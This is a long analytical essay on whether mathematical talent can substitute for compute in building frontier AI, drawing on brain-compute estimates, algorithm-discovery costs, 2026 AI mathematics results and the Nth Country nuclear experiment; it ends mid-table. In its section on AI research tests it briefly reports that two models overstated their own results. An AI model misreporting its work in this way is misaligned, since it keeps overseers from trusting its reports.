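The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. The chips that trained DeepSeek V3, at 700 watts each, used around 2 million kilowatt-hours, about 370 times as much. This gap is weak evidence that the brain learns by better methods, because neurons may use less energy than silicon for the same work.

Counting operations gives a fairer comparison. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, studied how much computation it would take to match the brain's abilities. Estimates based on what neurons and synapses do mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. Over 30 years, that adds up to about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. Renting chips to perform that many operations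 would cost about $2 million.

The brain also learns from much less text than a language model does. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million by the age of 30, while DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. People also learn from sight and touch, so this comparison overstates the difference, but few researchers would say today's training methods use data efficiently.

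The main statement of the small-compute view is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement" by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms. Byrnes defends a scenario that was common in the field a decade or two ago, in which a small team using very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He expects this to come from a different kind of AI from today's language models, and he cites the human cortex as evidence that such an AI is possible.

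In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a very low limit on chips outside international monitoring, and suggest eight of the best chips of 2024. They want the limit this low because nobody knows how little compute would be enough for a dangerous system, and better methods keep lowering the amount.

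Across Carlsmith's range, eight H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed would need anywhere from eight weeks to 1,500 years to do 30 years of the brain's computation, with 15 years the figure at 10¹⁵. Memory could make it slower still. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an older forum essay, estimates that the brain reads and writes 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in 30 years, and that graphics chips move data 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than they calculate. At that speed, eight chips would need centuries at the middle of the range. The essay predicts that superintelligence will take far more compute than GPT-4 did.

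The existence of the brain also does not show that people can easily find out how it learns. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and neuroscientists have not yet worked out its learning method. If a much better method existed and people could find it, some well-paid researcher would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

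These exceptions do little to support his case, because anyone could test a wheeled suitcase in an afternoon, while a small team might not be able to recognise a better AI method if it had one. People have also overestimated the chance of such breakthroughs before, as the CIA probably did in 1985 when it gave Soviet optical computing and similar fields about even odds.

### What single discoveries cost

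In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, measured how much compute researchers needed to discover 36 methods later used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. For each method, he added up the compute used by all the models trained for the original paper.

The table gives some of his figures, with the time that eight H100s would need at a quarter of their peak speed.

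| Method | Year | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into frequent fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 75 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 6 hours |
| FlashAttention, which speeds up attention on graphics chips | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 years |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
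| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 6 years |

Barnett asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have allowed about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Both caps together would have allowed 11 to 13 of the 23 methods for which he gives the hardware. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods much, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

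However, newer methods have tended to take more compute to develop. None of the eight methods from 2024 fits under the GPT-2 cap. Among methods that needed more than a trivial amount of computation, the compute used to develop a new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If that continues, the typical method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, and the typical team will have about 1,000 H100s. A country with a few thousand chips could still do such research, but a small, poorly equipped team could not.

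Another nine methods took almost no computation to test, but most of them required many chips at once. Some spread a model over thousands of chips, so they don't help someone who has only eight.

Barnett's figures leave out some of the compute used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and most omit later tests on larger models. He also counted only methods that later proved useful, so the figures exclude the compute needed to sort them from the many that did not. But the figures overstate how much compute the work required, since researchers who were short of it would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner.

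Companies produced 29 of the 36 methods and universities only seven, even though universities could have afforded about half of the 36. Part of this gap may be bias, since developers tend to cite their own work. But the companies also had engineers, data and a reason to build large models. Bell Labs had similar advantages when it turned Soviet theory into a working product.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

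Some methods save little compute in small models and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a mixture of experts that might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect over three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 model. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same web text. For each design, they first tried eight learning rates (the size of the steps in training) at a range of model sizes, so that poor settings would not distort the comparison. They scored the models by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the actual next token. Text is never fully predictable, so they assumed loss could not fall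 below 1.9.

They found that the part of the loss above 1.9 shrinks as C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute. Halving that part therefore takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much compute, for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Each halving multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

When the results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold. All the gains together cut it about 3,360-fold, and scale-dependent gains account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms. At the small scale of the experiments, the total was under 100-fold, including other studies' estimates for data, tokens and mixtures of experts.

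Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, and they favoured larger models. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule reduces the compute needed only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, but about sevenfold at 10²³. A team limited to small models would have had little reason to notice the mistake. Barnett calculates that the Chinchilla experiments used 10²³ operations, which would take eight H100s 20 months.

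Small developers have benefited from better methods too. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was much larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability keeps falling, though more slowly at very small scales.

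Davidson thinks scale-dependence matters little inside an AI company because the company probably compares its new methods with ones only a few months old. In his hypothetical example, a year's new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient at the new model's scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale, which is a third as large. But a state with 1% of the leader's compute is more than four threefold reductions below the leader. If the efficiency gain shrank by the same proportion with each reduction, the year's new methods would give that state almost nothing. The real pattern is surely less regular, and some methods, such as latent attention, are especially useful on weak chips.

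### The transformer

The transformer is the best example of a cheap discovery. According to Barnett, the eight researchers' experiments at Google, including the tests that removed one part of the design at a time, ran on a single machine with eight P100 chips. One H100 could repeat them in about two days for around $90. Even if failed attempts took a hundred times as much compute, they would cost only about $9,000. The transformer's advantage was visible early, since even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM.

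But the transformer had little effect on the world until someone trained a large one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ operations by the usual formula. That is about 8,000 times the compute of all the experiments in the original transformer paper, and V4 Pro took 250,000 times the compute of those experiments. A small state could have invented the transformer in 2017, but it could not have trained GPT-3 on the same machine. Its best hope would have been to keep the idea secret while it bought more chips, but few people then knew how valuable the idea was.

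Byrnes could reply that a brain-like method would be different, since the brain does not need a data centre. The example of the transformer doesn't rule that out, but it does show that a method discovered with little compute can still need a lot of compute to use. Such discoveries are therefore not evidence that a small group can reach the frontier.

### Learning about large models from small ones

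Theory could help more modestly by letting researchers predict how a method will behave at full scale before they run it at that scale. Whitfill and Wu multiply their count of full-scale experiments by x, the number of times smaller than full size a model can be and still give results researchers trust.

Suppose the leader spends one unit of compute on training and nine on research, and x is 10. It can then run 90 useful experiments. A state with one unit for research on models of the same size could also run 90 if its x were 90, which would mean its theorists could trust experimental models nine times smaller than the leader's. Mathematicians might be good at developing the theory for this, but the state would still lack the compute for the final run, and the leader could adopt the theory once it learned of it.

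Current theory is a long way from making large amounts of compute unnecessary. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between their two exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of total progress ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

The newest evidence on how much methods could improve comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It measured each model before any post-training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why the company published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks that the intelligence of these systems comes mainly from learning to predict, and that most other techniques only make use of it. He calls loss "log-perplexity".

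GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are losses in natural logarithms, the typical probability that each model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

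Under a scaling law like the one Gundlach and colleagues fitted, each equal drop in loss takes more compute than the last. Steady growth in compute would therefore make loss fall more and more slowly, so something else must have changed. The gain in effective compute is hard to estimate because it depends on the lowest loss possible on this code. With their transformer exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take seven times as much compute if that minimum were zero, but over 130 times as much if it were 0.5.

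Better methods probably account for part of the acceleration, but its cause is disputed. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the spare compute it had built up. This fits Mowshowitz's observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then started improving with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, the seven-fold figure partly reflects catching up, and the pace may fall again.

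The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation. Models' abilities have also not clearly accelerated as loss has. METR reported in December that the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index showed no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesises that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve and warned that loss leaves out everything models learn through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training.

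The data make it hard to argue that pretraining had run out of room for improvement. OpenAI thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as has already happened in mathematics. But all of the gains so far came from a laboratory with some of the most compute in the world. According to gw, OpenAI's research ideas produced little visible gain in pretraining until it could do large runs again. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute, because the losses alone do not show how much compute each model took. Pachocki's post gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but does not explain how to reach it.

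### Evidence that would settle the question

The clearest evidence for the small-compute path would be a very capable model from a group with very few chips. Eight H100s running for a year at a quarter of their peak speed do about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of what V4 Pro's pretraining took. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, ordinary progress would take four to five years to close the gap. If a group matched V4 Pro on eight chips within a year of its release, it would have found something much better than the usual improvements.

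The group would have to start from random parameters and avoid training on text written by stronger models, since distillation would draw on the compute used to train those models. The model would also need to do well on tests written after its training, and other teams would need to reproduce the result. A model that reached that level from a few hundred million words would support Byrnes's view in particular, because that is roughly how much language a person learns from.

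A weaker sign could come sooner, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiment is cheap enough for almost any university to repeat with a new design in place of the transformer. If the new design beat the transformer eightfold in tiny models, and its loss also fell faster as compute grew, it would have much the same advantage over the transformer that the transformer had over the LSTM. That result would show that a small group can still make a major discovery, but not that the group can do without large machines.

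The lack of such results so far is only moderate evidence against Byrnes's view. In his scenario, the system looks unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so the first clear evidence might come too late for governments to act. This risk is the strongest reason to limit small clusters, but even a limit of eight H100s would leave plenty of room for discoveries, because eight H100s are about 100 times as fast as the machine on which Google's researchers developed the transformer.

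## Can compute now supply mathematical talent?

Good researchers save compute by choosing good experiments, and until recently only people could choose well. A state with many strong mathematicians therefore had an advantage that a richer rival could not simply buy. In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems in mathematics and cryptography that specialists had worked on for years. The companies running these systems published enough detail to estimate the cost of some solutions.

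### Four results from 2026

HAWK is a proposed scheme for digital signatures that even a quantum computer should be unable to forge. Experts had examined it for two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the strength of its keys (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to 2 × 10¹⁹.

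The model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same cost. The human contribution included a prompt telling the model to ignore easy findings and look for hard ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). HAWK did not yet protect any real systems.

The second result, from September, used far more compute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. An unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

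According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They finished about 88 hours after the project began and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens the agents wrote, including those on other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

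OpenAI's staff steered the agents a good deal. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them the solution. They also used a coding agent to collect each group's best ideas for the others. The project started with a rumour about two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who turned out to have solved another version of the problem without viscosity.

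Someone thinking at the speed of speech, about 200 tokens a minute, for 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to produce 130 billion tokens. That is more than five months of full-time work by all 12,224 Soviet mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's data, at about $1,200 per person per year. The agents surely repeated one another a lot, so this comparison overstates how much useful thinking they did.

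OpenAI's October release was much cheaper per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 solved or partly solved problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave an internal model. Most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues guess is worth $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000.

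One of these results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT who had spent seven years on related questions, heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, which they had planned to spend months writing up, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

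People did little to find the October proofs but now have much work to do on them. The day after the release, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody yet understood any of them. Unique Games came with a Lean version, as did 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs and repaired 14.

In November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers. Alpöge, an expert in number theory, contributed more than the people behind the October proofs did. In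 a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he describes guiding the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end. The compute cost is unknown. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written, without AI, a 900-page draft proof that other mathematicians are still checking.

### Does the skill carry over to AI research?

Mathematics suits AI systems because checking a formal proof takes little compute. OpenAI's model failed on about nine out of ten problems in October, but failures matter little when a checker can reject them. A new training method is harder to check because someone has to train a model with it, often a large one. Williams thinks the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, but that it might also speed up AI research.

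*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose experiments well. Its eight open-ended tasks cover areas such as selecting training text and fine-tuning models, and each attempt is allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, so coding skill does not affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help, and the best attempt became the standard.

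Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so a score that took an expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

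Unlike much real research, each of these tasks came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had not worked under the same restriction. Models also judged evidence less carefully than the strongest experts, who first measured how much a result varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

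Two other tests were much less favourable to the models. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

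The most likely explanation is that models are better at improving a result with known ideas than at finding new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some copied a known recipe, many combined or modified published ideas, and none contained a newly invented part. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. Epoch AI's test is better evidence about invention, but it put the models at a disadvantage because it compared a few attempts with a human method that had already succeeded and left out the human ideas that had failed.

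More compute also seems to improve a model's judgement somewhat. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose 1.38-fold at 53% greater cost, although the confidence interval includes no gain. A laboratory can therefore already replace some talent with compute when choosing experiments within a set problem. There is much less evidence that it can do so when deciding which problems to work on, which the test did not cover.

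### What a state with few chips loses

Suppose a leader has ten times a state's experiment compute, and both have researchers as good as the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test. If the leader lets a model like Opus 5.5 choose its experiments, its advantage grows from 10-fold to 23-fold. If the state uses the same model, the advantage returns to 10-fold, but the state can no longer narrow it by having better researchers for this kind of work. This assumes that efficiency measured on one chip carries over to large experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test.

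The state can also run fewer AI researchers. Developers running the same model get AI labour in proportion to their chips, so the state, with a tenth of the leader's chips, gets a tenth of the labour. It also has to divide those chips between running the AI researchers and testing their ideas, whereas human mathematicians use no chips while they think.

A state with fewer chips can make up for some of this by running them longer. At $2 an hour for an H100, $6.5 million pays for about 3.3 million hours, the equivalent of 37,000 chips running for the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes project. A state with 1,000 chips and the same model could do that much work in about four and a half months. The delay might not matter for a theorem or an attack on a cipher, just as the M-20's slowness hardly mattered in a chess match by telegraph, but it would matter for a state trying to keep up with a leader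 in AI.

### Who can use the models

All of this depends on access to the model, and for some time after each advance only the company that built the model could use its talent. When OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results, it had not released the model behind them, and it said in October that it was working to do so responsibly. Mythos was also unreleased when Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, as the cryptographer Green (2026) noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*.

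Publicly available models may not be far behind, however. In August OpenAI published ten results from another unreleased model and said that each had cost less than $2,000. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that Claude Fable, which was public, had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt and without the internet. He works for a rival of OpenAI, but the claim is plausible given how quickly these abilities spread between laboratories in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) also mentions a scheme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the best ChatGPT models.

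A state that rents a model depends on its owner, which can raise prices or refuse service. The Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation allegedly gained access through resellers, so a ban would not keep everyone out, but running 10,000 agents for days through borrowed accounts would be hard to hide.

Renting can also reveal what a state is working on. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products during their research on fluids. OpenAI said nobody there had seen their work and that it had not accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. A government that wanted to keep a new training method secret would have good reason not to discuss it with a foreign company's model.

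Downloading an open-weight model avoids both problems. At the usual lag of four to eight months, one as good as the model that solved Navier–Stokes would appear between January and May 2027. It would probably take longer, because that lag is measured against released models, and the laboratories' internal models are further ahead. A state that waits for such a model will have good mathematical ability, but so will everyone else who downloads it, and the leader will have something better by then.

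### When human judgement is scarce

There is a serious argument that talent will become more valuable. If proofs and experiments are easy to produce, the scarce skill is choosing which ones are worth pursuing, and people still seem to be better at that. Alpöge set the direction on the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Somebody also has to work out what hundreds of new proofs mean. On this view, the Soviet seminars taught the skill that is now needed, which is judging what is worth working on.

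Tadepalli's model supports part of this argument. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and people have to do the rest, unlimited compute would multiply the output of a given staff by about 370. Only more people or more automation could raise it further. Each additional researcher would add several hundred times as much output as the same person could without AI.

But extra researchers add most to research where compute is plentiful. Suppose a leader and a state have staffs of equal size, the leader's chips supply AI labour equal to 1,000 times its staff, and the state's chips supply 100 times. By Tadepalli's formula, the state then produces about a third as much research as the leader. Doubling the staff would raise the leader's output by 56% but the state's by only 23%, because the state is short of AI labour too. These inputs are invented, and adding experiment compute to the model would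 probably widen the difference.

A laboratory with plenty of chips could therefore afford to pay a good researcher more than the state could, and the researcher would get more done there. A state with open borders would probably lose many of its best people to such laboratories, much as the former Soviet republics lost many of theirs after 1991.

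## How many states could build dangerous AI systems?

Even with emigration, dozens of countries have enough good mathematicians and engineers to staff an AI laboratory, but only the United States and China have enough chips to train models near the frontier. A forecast of how many states could build dangerous AI therefore depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts states with enough talent or states with enough chips.

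### Counting people and counting chips

If talent were the only requirement, many states could build dangerous AI systems. Eight researchers developed the transformer, and most of the people behind DeepSeek-V2 were recent graduates. Thirty-seven countries competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 1986, and more than 100 do now. If a third of those could assemble a hundred strong engineers, more than 30 states would qualify.

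If compute is the measure, very few states could build dangerous AI systems. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Poleg's chart of training compute in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows almost none outside the United States and China.

Counting skilled people makes sense if talent can easily substitute for compute, and counting chips makes sense if talent can barely substitute for it. For frontier AI, the historical evidence favours counting chips. The Soviet Union had the talent to lead in computing but fell years behind, and China, which has far more compute than Russia or France, is closer to the frontier than either.

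Counting chips works less well for identifying which states could reach a fixed level of ability, because a state that is always behind can still reach it eventually. A chip count would leave Russia out entirely, yet Russian companies now have models about as good as the best American ones of a year or a year and a half ago.

Ownership figures are also easy to misread, because a group's share of compute can fall while its total grows. The share held outside the five American companies fell from 37% to 29% in under two years, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, everyone else would have had about four times as much compute at the end of the period as at the start. The frontier became more concentrated while the number of organisations able to train a model of a given size grew.

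### The Nth Country Experiment

A similar forecast about nuclear weapons can now be checked against history. After France's first nuclear test in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of other states would get the bomb. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, started an experiment to find out how far a few physicists could get without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the records of the experiment that the government has agreed to release.

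Livermore chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only open literature, though the laboratory ran unclassified computer calculations for them. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

The project was supposed to last a year but took about three years and roughly three person-years of work. The physicists said they could have finished a simple uranium bomb much sooner. They chose a plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze the metal, partly because the problem was more interesting. Their final design was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them only after their last briefing that it would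 have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the bomb, so this judgment is an expert's opinion. Two Livermore physicists wrote a critique of the design, but the government has withheld most of their critique. The Nuclear Museum, an American history site, notes that some experts doubt the designers' confidence. Frank also thought that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, but many countries had a few physicists that good.

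The plutonium was much harder to get than the design. The report estimated that a reactor and the plants to process 50 kilograms would cost $60 million, or nearly $600 million in today's money, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Three years of a young physicist's salary came to perhaps $50,000, less than a thousandth of that $60 million.

Dobson and Selden believed their bomb would work without a test explosion, but they saw no way to design a hydrogen bomb without one. Their reading was enough to repeat what Los Alamos had achieved 20 years earlier, and it helped that they knew a bomb was possible. Anything more advanced needed experiments. Those trying to catch up in AI are in a similar position, since they can read which methods worked but need compute for experiments to go further.

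### Kennedy's forecast

As a presidential candidate in 1960, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). On 21 March 1963, as president, he told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes a later answer in which he raised the possible number to 25.

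| Year | Kennedy's warning | States that had tested or probably possessed a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The figures in the last column include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and India, which tested a device in 1974 but probably built usable weapons only later. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

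Kennedy's numbers were reasonable as a count of states that could have built a bomb. Two things kept the actual number far lower.

The first was fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the useful kind, so a state has to enrich it in large plants or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically. These plants are expensive and hard to hide, and they need equipment that few countries sell. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design on the black market but never made a weapon. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

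The second was political choice. West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden had the scientists and the industry, and Sweden abandoned a weapons research programme in the late 1960s. Many states relied on American protection, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work in the 1970s under American pressure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let states promise not to build bombs and gave inspectors a way to check. Kennedy may have made his own warning less accurate by using the danger to argue for a ban on nuclear tests.

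Political choice probably did more to keep the total low than the difficulty of getting material. Pakistan and North Korea, which were poor and had weak industries, got the material because their governments wanted it badly enough. Most of the states missing from Kennedy's list in 1975 were richer and could have done the same.

### Differences between bombs and models

Kennedy's error might suggest that warnings about the spread of AI are also too high. There are several reasons not to rely on this.

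Unlike a nuclear bomb, which a state must decide to build, a dangerous AI model can come from a company trying to build a useful one. A model that finds and fixes errors in software can usually find errors to exploit as well. Governments also want good AI for their economies and armies, so many more of them will pay for general models than ever paid for nuclear weapons programmes. They would lose much more by agreeing not to build such models than Sweden did by giving up the bomb.

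The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, unlike the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb, which depends on physics and hardly changes. Anyone with a trained model can also copy it, whereas every bomb needs its own plutonium. The nuclear comparison is most useful for a state that has to train its own model, because such a state depends on a scarce material that others control.

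### The falling cost of a fixed level

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders also move ahead. They conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first and that others will get it later.

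Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the usual estimate for language models. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is about 1.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 each year. Matching a training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 billion ÷ 4.2³, or about $13.5 million, after three years.

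A state whose budget is ten times too small would have enough after ln 10 ÷ ln 4.2 = 1.6 years. If its methods were three times better than everyone else's, it would have enough ln 3 ÷ ln 4.2 = 0.77 years sooner, or about nine months. So excellent researchers would save the state less than a year, and only if it kept its methods secret.

Other estimates of the rates change the results somewhat. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, while the methods that Mertens and colleagues tracked improved about 3.8-fold a year. The last row describes a state that cannot buy better chips.

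| Efficiency gain per year | Price-performance gain per year | Cost of a $1 billion run after three years | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Time saved by methods three times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
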